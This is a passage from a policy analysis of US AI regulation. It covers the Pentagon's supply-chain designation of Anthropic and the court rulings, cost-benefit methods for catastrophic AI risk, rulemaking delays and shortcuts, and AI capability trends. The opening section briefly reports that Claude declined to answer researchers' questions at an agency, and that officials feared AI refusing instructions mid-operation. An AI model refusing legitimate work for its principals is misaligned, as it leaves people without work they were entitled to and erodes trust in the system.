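The Pentagon mainly argued that it could not depend on software that might refuse an instruction during a military operation, and officials feared that such a refusal could cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

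Anthropic replied that it had done nothing malicious, that a less drastic response was available, and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI. Some of the Pentagon's evidence also weakened during the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

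Anthropic won one case and lost the other:

- On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one designation. The judge found that its statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.
- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by 2 to 1. Its statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that this doesn't require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it did.

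The appeals court attributed the designation to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's public advocacy. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the statute required before excluding a supplier, but treated this as harmless error. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

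The Pentagon has a strong claim to choose software it can rely on, but it could have stopped buying Claude without declaring its maker a security risk. The designation pressured Anthropic by threatening its business with other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants.

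A developer that voluntarily restricts dangerous uses of its model may lose far more than one contract if an agency objects. If a statute required the restriction, the agency would find it much harder to treat the developer's compliance as a security risk.

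## Weighing costs against a disaster that may never happen

Even with clear statutory authority, an agency still has to persuade the White House that the example rule is worth its cost. Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, allows an agency to issue a rule only after a "reasoned determination" that the rule's benefits justify its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order had required benefits to outweigh costs. Clinton's order is less strict and allows for benefits that are hard to measure, so an agency can argue for a rule against a disaster that has never happened.

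### What the agency has to calculate

The order requires the fullest analysis for "economically significant" rules. These are mainly rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The example rule would almost certainly qualify. The agency has to explain why the country needs the rule, compare it with alternatives, and put a dollar value on benefits and costs where it can. Unless its statute requires otherwise, the agency should choose the option with the largest net benefit. Independent agencies now have to do this too, under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

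The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent office, sets out the detailed instructions in Circular A-4. To value protection against a risk, an analyst starts with expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. By this measure, removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million is worth $1,000.

If the loss is in lives, the analyst also needs the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. American agencies mostly infer this value from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. In 2021 their main estimates ran from $11.8 million to about $12.2 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to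 Prevent Catastrophes?*

Discounting then reduces the value of benefits and costs that come later. At 7 percent a year, $107 next year counts as $100 today.

### The circular's revision and return

OMB issued Circular A-4 in 2003 and told agencies to discount future costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate approximated what savers earned on government bonds after inflation, and the higher rate approximated the return on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration cut the default rate to 2 percent, dropped the 7 percent rate and allowed lower rates for the distant future (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023, *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis*).

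OMB (2023) said it had set the default discount rate by much the same method as in 2003, averaging the real return on long-term federal debt over 30 years. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, thought the rate was probably too low because monetary policy had held interest rates down for part of that period. He had reviewed the draft for OMB and suggested a default nearer 3 percent.

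The revision also changed how agencies should treat risk. The 2003 text generally lets them assume risk neutrality, which means treating a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. The 2023 text dropped that assumption. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, objected that regulation affects large populations, where average results matter more than any one person's fear of loss. OMB agreed that risk aversion matters little when a rule has small effects on each person, but said some risks are large and concentrated enough for it to matter. Dudley's argument is weakest for catastrophes, because losses average out only if they don't hit everyone at once.

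A footnote in the April 2023 draft encouraged analysts to ask whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023) welcomed the footnote but pointed out a problem in the main text, which told agencies to cover the important benefits and costs "likely" to result from a rule. An agency could read "likely" as permission to leave out a disaster that probably won't happen.

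Agencies began using the new circular for proposed rules in March 2024. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it, and OMB restored the 2003 version in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025). The 2003 version was still in force when Cordes wrote in February 2026, and OMB does not appear to have replaced it since.

Robinson points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB left in place a similar 2023 revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programs. OMB still listed that version in May 2026. An agency might therefore use one set of assumptions for a program that pays for AI safety tests and another for a rule that requires them.

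### Ten rules out for each new one

Trump's January 2025 order also told agencies to identify at least ten rules to repeal for each new one they propose, up from two in his first term. The savings from those repeals must offset the new rule's costs, as far as the law allows. If the example rule cost $1 billion a year, the agency would have to find ten rules whose repeal would together save about that much.

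The order counts only costs, so a rule that saved thousands of lives would need the same offset as an equally costly rule that saved none. This is a harder test than Executive Order 12866 for any expensive safety rule, however good the evidence. But the order exempts rules on national security functions, and OMB's director can exempt others. A President could probably use one of these exemptions to issue the example rule, but could also cite the offset requirement as a reason to refuse it.

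### The break-even probability

Suppose the example rule costs $1 billion a year and guards against one kind of event, which would kill 100,000 Americans. At $13 million a life, a little above the 2021 estimates to allow for inflation, the loss would be $1.3 trillion. An analyst can then divide the cost by the loss:

$1 billion ÷ $1.3 trillion ≈ 1 in 1,300

The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the event by at least that much, which is equivalent to preventing an average of 77 deaths a year. Whether the rule can achieve this break-even reduction in probability depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

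| Yearly chance without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 77 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | More than all of it, so the rule fails |

Two officials could agree on the cost, the death toll and the value of a life and still reach opposite conclusions, because one accepts the probability in the first row and the other accepts the one in the last. They would learn very slowly from experience which of them was right, since decades could easily pass without the event under any of the three probabilities.

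The threshold also depends on the rule's cost and on whose deaths are counted. If the rule cost $10 billion a year, perhaps because it delayed useful models, it would have to lower the risk by 1 in 130. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on American residents and report effects abroad separately. If 90,000 of the 100,000 victims lived abroad, the main analysis would count only 10,000 deaths, and the threshold would be 1 in 130 even at the original cost. The calculation also leaves out injuries and economic damage, which could be larger than the value of the lives lost. Including them would lower the threshold.

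A catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it looks small by this measure. Fifty deaths at $13 million each come to $650 million. A rule that cost $1 billion a year would fail a cost-benefit test that counted only deaths, even if it prevented one such event every year.

Delay also weakens the case. Suppose this year's $1 billion lowers the chance of a disaster 30 years from now.

| When the disaster would happen | Discount rate | Value today of the $1.3 trillion loss | Break-even reduction |
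|---|---|---|---|
| This year | None | $1.3 trillion | 1 in 1,300 |
| In 30 years | 2 percent | About $718 billion | About 1 in 720 |
| In 30 years | 3 percent | About $536 billion | About 1 in 540 |
| In 30 years | 7 percent | About $171 billion | About 1 in 170 |

Under the restored circular, the same precaution could pass at a 3 percent discount rate and fail at 7 percent. Winter and colleagues suggest a zero rate for irreversible harm. They argue that discounting assumes people can invest a resource today and have more of it later, which isn't true of something lost for good. They acknowledge the counterargument that a zero rate can sometimes encourage governments to postpone protection.

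The discount rate matters less for AI than for slower dangers such as climate change. If the disaster were five years away, even a 7 percent rate would only move the threshold from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 930. Guesses about the probability of the disaster differ by far more than that.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade.

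They then propose ten years of spending on vaccines, protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume this would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

1. Each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, because it would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people.
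2. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted for ten years at 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion.

The package passes even though the calculation ignores foreign lives. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on caring about distant generations. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

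These four steps don't use the 17 percent estimate, though it looks like the most controversial number. The result depends on the 0.1-point reduction, and the package would break even at about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point figure by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The overall risk matters only indirectly, because removing 0.1 points from a 1.85 percent risk is much more plausible than removing 0.1 points from a 0.1 percent risk.

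In the discussion below an online version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, one reader objected that the package as a whole passes only narrowly, so its less effective parts may fail if the government judges them separately. The reader added that analysts usually frown on letting speculative estimates decide a large spending choice. Thornley replied that the main calculation uses deliberately cautious assumptions, and that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. The first reply is stronger because nobody can check whether a guess about an unprecedented event is unbiased.

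The case for pandemic spending is stronger than the case for AI spending because it can be based on a disaster that happened, and AI has no comparable record. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If preparation lowered the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The package includes only about $10 billion for AI, for research and governance work, so it is little help in judging a rule that could keep valuable products off the market.

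### When protection or disaster changes the whole economy

Cost-benefit analysis usually treats each project separately and approves it if the benefits exceed the cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that this approach can lead to bad decisions when the projects are very large. Paying to prevent one catastrophe makes people poorer, so each additional dollar spent to prevent another is a greater sacrifice.

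Their model measures benefits and costs as permanent shares of everything people consume. Take five equal threats. Suppose people would give up 20 percent of their consumption to remove any one of them, and removing it costs only 15 percent. Each project passes on its own. With a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), the model gives this score for removing *n* of the threats, where a higher score is better:

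(1 + 0.25*n*) × 0.85^*n*

Doing nothing scores 1. Removing two threats scores highest, at 1.08. Removing all five scores 0.998, slightly worse than doing nothing, and leaves people with only 44 percent of their original consumption.

Ranking the projects doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples with three threats, removing the first has by far the best return and would be the right choice if society could remove only one. Yet the best policy is to remove the second and third threats and leave the first.

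The effect disappears when projects are small and few. The example rule's assumed cost is about one thirty-thousandth of the American economy, so an agency can safely evaluate it separately from other projects. A long halt to AI development, or a government program against every serious risk at once, would need the more complicated analysis.

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a different problem, about disasters with no obvious upper limit. The break-even calculation assumed an event of one size, but disasters vary in size, and in some fields the worst ones are not rare enough to ignore. Suppose an event that kills 100,000 people has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only five times rarer. Expected deaths are then 100 a year from events of that size, 200 from events ten times as deadly, and 400 from events a hundred times as deadly. The rarest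 events, which nobody has observed, contribute most of the total. Statisticians call this a fat-tailed distribution.

Weitzman's main example was climate change. Phillips-Robins explains that scientists could be 95 percent sure that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than five degrees of warming and still disagree greatly about the chance of higher temperatures. There is little chance of more than about six degrees if the distribution is normal, but an over 1 percent chance of more than ten degrees if it is fat-tailed.

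Weitzman showed that the expected loss becomes infinite if the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its severity grows, and if people value each remaining dollar more and more as they approach ruin. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, society should then spend almost everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be infinite, because nothing in this calculation is worse than human extinction, and people accept some risk of death for other things they value. But an analyst who caps the loss has to choose the cap, and the answer may depend heavily on that choice. Weitzman's result is a good reason to distrust an analysis that considers only a typical disaster, but an agency can't use it to determine how much to spend.

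### Deciding without a reliable probability

Break-even analysis is the easiest alternative for an agency to use, because the 2003 circular already allows it. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorist attacks, whose probability is also hard to estimate. It works well when almost everyone agrees on which side of the threshold the true figure falls. It can't settle whether the example rule is justified, because informed people disagree about whether the reduction would exceed 1 in 1,300. Under the circular, agencies should also provide a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects reach $1 billion a year, so OIRA could still ask for probabilities.

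An agency could instead compare how each policy would perform in several detailed scenarios, as *Incorporating Catastrophic Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* recommends. In one scenario for the example rule, a model might help a small group make a pathogen. In another, tests might delay a useful model by months for no benefit. The comparison would show which assumptions matter, though officials would still have to decide how seriously to take each scenario.

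The precautionary principle asks governments to act against a grave threat before anyone can prove it. Cass Sunstein, who later ran OIRA under President Obama, has criticized broad versions because acting and not acting often both carry serious risks. Stopping an AI model, for example, might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defended a narrower rule for catastrophes. Under this rule, regulators who can't assign probabilities may choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, but they should consider its costs and any new dangers it creates.

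Phillips-Robins rejects this approach. He points out that no policy can rule out a severe pandemic, so officials can't use a rule about worst outcomes to decide which precautions to take or how many. If they limit the rule to plausible threats, they need a probability to decide what is plausible. He also argues that officials can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them, because if they do nothing, they are still assuming the danger is small enough to accept.

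Sunstein is right that officials have to bet, but having to bet doesn't make their probability estimates reliable. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on that number. Sunstein's rule is most useful when a precaution has small downsides and is easy to reverse. Delaying the release of an open-weight model by three months loses three months of its benefits, but the developer can never recall the model once it is released. The delay is worth more if testers are likely to learn something during it.

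Congress can also take the decision out of the cost-benefit framework. Existing statutes do this in several ways:

- The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them.
- The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" from reactors. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that regulators may not weigh costs in deciding what is adequate, but may do so for extra protection beyond it.
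- Since 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act has told the EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and then to consider cost when it chooses the restrictions.

The chemicals law may be the best model for the example rule. Officials would first decide whether a capability was too dangerous to release, then look for the cheapest safeguard that addressed the danger. Congress would still need to define "too dangerous", because a vague standard would only move the argument about probability to another stage. Agencies usually prepare a cost-benefit analysis for OIRA even when the statute forbids them to base the decision on it.

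Ignoring cost completely can produce bad rules. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm. Money and staff used to remove a trivial risk can't protect people from a larger one, and a cost-benefit test requires officials to consider that tradeoff. But OIRA's review is not entirely even-handed, because nobody has to do the same calculation for a decision not to regulate.

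### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If a disaster is bad enough, almost any chance of preventing it can seem worth the money. Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that figure, the example rule would pass a cost-benefit analysis if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 600,000, and no test could show whether it did. Posner also considered the suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Anyone who can imagine a technology causing such a disaster could use the same arithmetic to demand a ban on it.

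Phillips-Robins shows why the simplest answer, ignoring probabilities below some cutoff, is awkward. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million people to the certainty of saving one, and would probably also accept a slightly smaller chance of saving many more. If each small step is an improvement, a long series of them ends with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people. Anyone who rejects that last bet has to explain which earlier step was wrong.

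He suggests that analysts should be more skeptical when the claimed benefit is larger. A program may plausibly save ten lives, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. In some statistical models, the probability an analyst should assign to a claimed benefit falls so quickly as the benefit grows that a larger claim makes a program less attractive. When an agency's calculation relies on a very small chance of a very large benefit, he would also require the agency to explain in words why its precaution should work.

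Shulman and Thornley's approach avoids much of the problem. Their calculation relies on lowering the risk by 1 in 1,000 over ten years, which is small but far larger than 1 in 600,000. They also limit spending to what people alive today are willing to pay for, so the method can't justify unlimited sacrifice for future generations. But an agency using this approach could still misjudge how much a precaution would lower the risk. That estimate depends partly on how large the risk is, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

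Opponents of a rule can also argue from tiny probabilities. A developer could claim that a model delayed by testing had a small chance of curing a major disease, and the expected loss from the delay might then exceed the expected benefit of the tests. Before calculating expected values, an agency should ask both sides which capability would cause the harm or the cure, what tests of that capability have found, and how much difference a delay would make.

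## Writing the rule: how long it takes and what can shorten it

An agency with clear authority and a cost-benefit analysis that OIRA accepts still has to take the example rule through notice and comment. Some major rules take less than a year, but contested ones often take two to four years and a few have taken more than ten. By then, few people may still use the AI models the agency had in mind.

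### What the agency has to produce

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calculates how long the ordinary procedure would take an agency that wanted to license AI models. The table adds the waiting period for major rules to those figures.

| Stage | What the agency produces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Proposed text, legal authority, supporting studies, cost-benefit analysis | No limit |
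| First OIRA review | Answers to questions from the White House and other agencies | Up to 90 days |
| Public comment | The published proposal, sometimes with hearings | Usually 30 to 60 days, or 180 for complex rules |
| Revision | Final text and a response to the comments | No limit |
| Second OIRA review | Answers to further questions | Up to 90 days |
| Waiting period | A copy of the final rule for Congress | At least 60 days |

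*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a survey from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, puts a typical OIRA review at about two and a half months. Two such reviews and a 30-day comment period would use up all 180 days that the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department, leaving no time to write the proposal or read the comments.

Agencies finish rules faster when they face a deadline, according to research by O'Connell and Jacob Gersen cited in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell 2008). But agencies also miss deadlines. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments required 452 separate actions from the EPA, and the agency completed many of them late.

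Drafting the proposal is often the longest step. A court may reject a final rule if the public could not have anticipated it from the proposal, or if the proposal left out a study the agency relied on, so agencies try to propose something close to the finished rule, often hundreds of pages long. For the example rule, officials would have to choose the dangerous capabilities, the tests and the passing scores, and give evidence for each choice. If researchers published a much better test during the comment period, the agency might have to propose the rule again before adopting it.

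The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get OMB's approval before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. This would apply even if fewer than ten companies train frontier models, because OMB's regulations treat any generally applicable rule as reaching at least ten. Mark and Scher say approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, because their total leaves out OMB's 60-day review. The agency could do much of this work alongside the first rulemaking. The requirement would cause more trouble later, when the agency might need a new approval each time it changed what developers had to report.

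### Has rulemaking become ossified?

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, called rulemaking "ossified" at a conference in 1990. Two years later the law professor Thomas McGarity developed the idea into a theory. He argued that courts, Presidents and Congress had demanded so much of agencies since the 1970s that agencies delayed rules, abandoned them, never started them or turned to less suitable methods. He put most of the blame on the courts, whose close review pushes agencies to write very long explanations.

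Researchers have since timed the process and reached very different results. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule the Interior Department issued over four decades and compared the years before and after 1976. Johnson (2008), in *Ossification's Demise*, studied the EPA. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, published *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* in 2016. A study in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that agencies face too few barriers.

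| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal | Most within one year, the vast majority within two |
| Johnson | EPA rules, 2001–2005 | Proposal | Generally 1.5 to 2 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First listing in the government's agenda of planned rules | Median of 401 days |
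| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules over about 20 years | Not stated in its summary | Average of 2.4 years, or 4.4 with an advance notice |

An advance notice adds a round of comments before the proposal. The Transportation Department now requires either an advance notice or a supplemental proposal for its most expensive rules.

The Yackees found only a small difference between the two periods and concluded that the evidence for ossification was fairly weak. Pierce (2012) replies in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that they counted only the time after an agency published its proposal. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules, most of them little known outside the field, which found that the agency spent an average of about 4 years on a rule before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. He applies that ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that most of its rules took six to eight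 years. The study doesn't support that estimate, because its rules set limits on toxic air pollution, a highly technical subject, and there is no evidence that Interior's staff needed as long.

Pierce's better objection is that the Yackees counted mostly routine rules, which he agrees agencies can issue quickly. He argues that ossification affects the hundred or so economically significant rules each year, and that an average across all of Interior's rules is almost useless for judging them. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The Yackees accept that some contested rules take very long and object only to treating them as typical, and Pierce concedes that most studies of the big rules cover just one or a few.

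Public Citizen and the Cato study both looked at the big rules, using the same government agenda, but reached very different figures for how long they took, partly because Public Citizen reports an average and Cato a median. A few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median, and in Cato's sample 46 percent of the rules took less than a year while 11 percent took more than five. Cato also included 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal. Excluding them raises the median to 440 days.

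For the example rule, it matters more which agency's rules it resembles. In Cato's sample, the agency that runs Medicare typically needed just over a year, the EPA's air office two and a half years, and OSHA about a decade. OSHA's rule on silica dust took more than 19 years, according to Public Citizen, although the agency expected it to save over 500 lives a year. Like OSHA's rules, the example rule would impose costs on companies that can afford to fight it.

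Strong support from the White House can make rulemaking much faster, however. The Obama administration finished 61 major rules under the 2010 financial reform and health care laws by the end of 2012. A President who badly wanted the example rule could probably have it within two years.

These studies time only the rules that agencies attempted. Johnson warns that the EPA may look fast because it avoided the most contentious subjects. He also found that opponents challenged 75 percent of its economically significant rules in court, which gives the agency a good reason to avoid writing them. The federal car safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall, and it largely gave up writing new standards in favor of recalling defective cars. An AI agency that did the same would wait for a model to cause harm before ordering the developer to withdraw it, which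 would be too late for an open-weight model.

In O'Connell's data, which cover 1983 to 2003, the number of proposed rules showed no overall trend, so agencies had not abandoned notice and comment. But rules issued without prior comment became more common relative to ordinary ones across many agencies, which suggests that officials wanted to avoid the procedure.

Newer figures are poor. *Regulatory Velocity*, from the anonymous test website frtracker.app, found that 100 recently finished rules took an average of 206 days to go from proposal to final rule. The sample mixes rules of every size, so the average is of little help in estimating how long a contested AI rule would take now.

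### Eight doublings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years allows eight doublings, a 256-fold increase. Suppose the best public models can handle 27-hour tasks when the agency starts work. If the trend held, they could handle tasks of about 6,900 hours when it finished, more than three years of full-time work for one person.

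The trend may not hold, and a time horizon does not measure danger. METR mostly uses software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when a task requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The estimates are also rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model, a spread of almost four doublings.

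Progress in real work looks slower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what models can do outside benchmarks. He may be right about the pace, but by OpenAI's estimate the share of these tasks that agents finish alone still doubled in seven months, which is very fast compared with a rulemaking.

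The comparison is a stronger reason to keep technical details out of the rule than to have no rule. A duty to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen remains useful however capable models become, but a particular test, or a pass mark based on this year's models, could be obsolete before the duty takes effect. The agency therefore needs to be able to change the tests faster than it can change the duty.

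### Skipping or postponing comments

The good-cause exception lets an agency issue an interim final rule, which it publishes first and takes comments on later. GAO examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them. For 53, including some of the same rules, they cited other statutes that let them skip comments. They asked for comments afterwards on all but one of the 116, but 64 had no later final version, which shows how easily an interim rule can become permanent.

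The pandemic shows how fast agencies can move in an obvious emergency. They normally issued ten or fewer major rules a year without first proposing them, but in 2020 they issued 45. The drawback was that only a third of the interim rules on Covid-19 came with information on economic effects, compared with 93 percent of interim rules from before the emergency.

GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were valid. Courts do, and they read the exception narrowly:

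- In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted a 2003 rule that let officials revoke the licenses of pilots they considered security risks. The September 11 attacks were more than a year old, but the court agreed that waiting for comments could leave a dangerous person with a license.
- In 2012 the same court rejected an interim EPA rule on truck engines and said it accepted good cause "only reluctantly".
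- In 2022 a trial judge struck down the mask requirement for planes and trains, partly because health officials had skipped comments without good cause. Covid-19 was still killing people at the time.

The example rule would probably not qualify. An agency may call comments "unnecessary" for technical corrections, but not for a power to stop the release of valuable products. It may call them "impracticable" if Congress sets a very short deadline, though judges often want more than a deadline. Agencies use the third ground, "contrary to the public interest", for emergencies. A general worry about future models is unlikely to be enough, especially after years of public debate in which officials could have taken comments. The agency would have a much better case if tests showed that a particular model could help build a weapon and its developer was about to release it, but it would then need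 an order about that model more than a rule for the whole industry.

Mark and Scher suggest that AI licensing might fit a separate exemption for military and foreign affairs. That seems doubtful for a rule about the safety of American commercial products, and agencies cited this exemption for only three of the 116 rules.

A direct final rule is even less suitable. The agency must withdraw it if anyone sends an adverse comment, so a single developer could stop the example rule. Otherwise it takes effect on a set date. GAO found 12 major direct final rules, 11 of them on energy or water conservation standards, and none was withdrawn because of an adverse comment.

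Guidance is the most useful shortcut. An agency can publish its reading of a law, or advice on how to comply, without taking public comment, and can change it in weeks. Guidance can't create a duty to test or a power to stop a release. But if a regulation required developers to test for named capabilities by sound methods, the agency could use guidance to describe the methods it currently considers sound. Companies would often treat that advice as binding because the agency would also judge their results. This would keep the tests up to date, but it would also let officials tighten the requirements in practice without public comment.

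### Should Congress exempt AI rules?

Mark and Scher propose that Congress exempt AI licensing from public comment, OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. They argue that a slow agency could not keep up as developers build more capable models with new methods. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt development of the most dangerous AI.

Congress can grant such exemptions. In 2020 it told the Small Business Administration to write rules for its pandemic loan program without prior notice, and the agency issued 30 major ones. But that program gave companies money, and developers have much more reason to fight a rule that keeps their products off the market. A judge who saw that the agency had not consulted them might also examine its reasons more skeptically.

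The exemption would also save less time than it seems to. Two typical OIRA reviews and a comment period take six or seven months, and answering the comments takes longer. But the agency would still have to draft the rule, which was the slowest part in the EPA study that Pierce cites. Mark and Scher acknowledge that officials would need considerable research before starting, because a court could strike down test criteria without evidence behind them.

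OIRA review rests on an executive order, so it is partly a separate question. A President who wants a rule can have OIRA finish in days. Congress could prevent a reluctant President from using the review to delay a rule, but the President could still tell the agency head to work slowly.

Public comment makes rules fairer and agencies more accountable. The Yackees point out that it also creates a record that judges can check and lets Congress learn of a decision before it is final. It also brings in information the agency lacks, which is especially valuable for AI because developers and outside researchers know things about models that officials don't. They might, for example, spot a weakness like the one in the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold. Without a public process, the agency would probably consult the largest companies anyway, and smaller developers would learn the result afterwards,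 as they did with the August framework.

Critics doubt that comments achieve much. Elliott compared the comment procedure to Kabuki theater because officials who really want advice get it elsewhere, and Elena Kagan repeated the comparison in a 2001 article, before she joined the Supreme Court. If the comparison is fair, agencies could drop the procedure and lose little advice, but they would also lose the public record it leaves, which matters when the same officials can stop a company's product.

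A narrower exemption looks better. The agency could take comments on the original rule, which sets out the agency's powers and their limits, and then add or replace tests through interim rules that take effect at once. Congress could make each interim rule lapse after a year unless the agency had answered comments on it and issued a final version, so that no interim rule became permanent through neglect.

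### Delay and cancellation by Congress

The 60-day wait for major rules comes from the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The wait starts when the rule is published or when both chambers of Congress have received it, whichever is later. Agencies can waive it for good cause. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies set the effective date too early for 119 of the 462 major rules they issued between January 2021 and January 2025. Officials said they weren't sure when a rule counted as received, since the law requires paper copies but doesn't define receipt.

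Sixty days is a small part of a multiyear process. Cancellation under the same act is a bigger threat, because the Senate can pass the joint resolution without the 60 votes that an ordinary bill needs. The President can veto the resolution, so cancellation mostly succeeds after a change of party, when the new President wants the predecessor's rules gone. Congress first canceled a rule this way in 2001, when it struck down an OSHA rule on workplace injuries that the Clinton administration had finished in its last months. It canceled 16 more rules in 2017 and 2018.

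Congress can cancel a rule in its next session if the rule reaches it in roughly the last 60 working days of the current one. If an agency started the example rule in January 2027 and took 2.4 years, it would finish around June 2029, under a new President. That President might be able to stop the rule without Congress. O'Connell notes that within hours of George W. Bush's inauguration in 2001, his chief of staff told agencies to withdraw rules not yet published in the Federal Register. To be fairly safe from both Congress and the new President, the agency would have to finish by about the summer of 2028, 18 months after it started.

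Canceling a rule also has a longer effect than repealing it, because the agency may not issue another rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. OSHA has never replaced the workplace injury rule. Elected members arguably should have the last word on a power to stop the release of AI models, but a resolution can only reject a whole rule, even if members object to just one test or threshold. After a later disaster, the agency might then need a new statute to require the same tests again.

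## Defending the rule in court

A developer that objects to the example rule can sue as soon as the agency issues it. It can argue that the agency lacks the power under the statute, that the agency reasoned badly, or that the rule violates a constitutional right. The agency can often fix bad reasoning with a better record and explanation, though that may take years. If the rule violates a constitutional right, the agency usually has to write a different one.

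### How judges test an agency's reasoning

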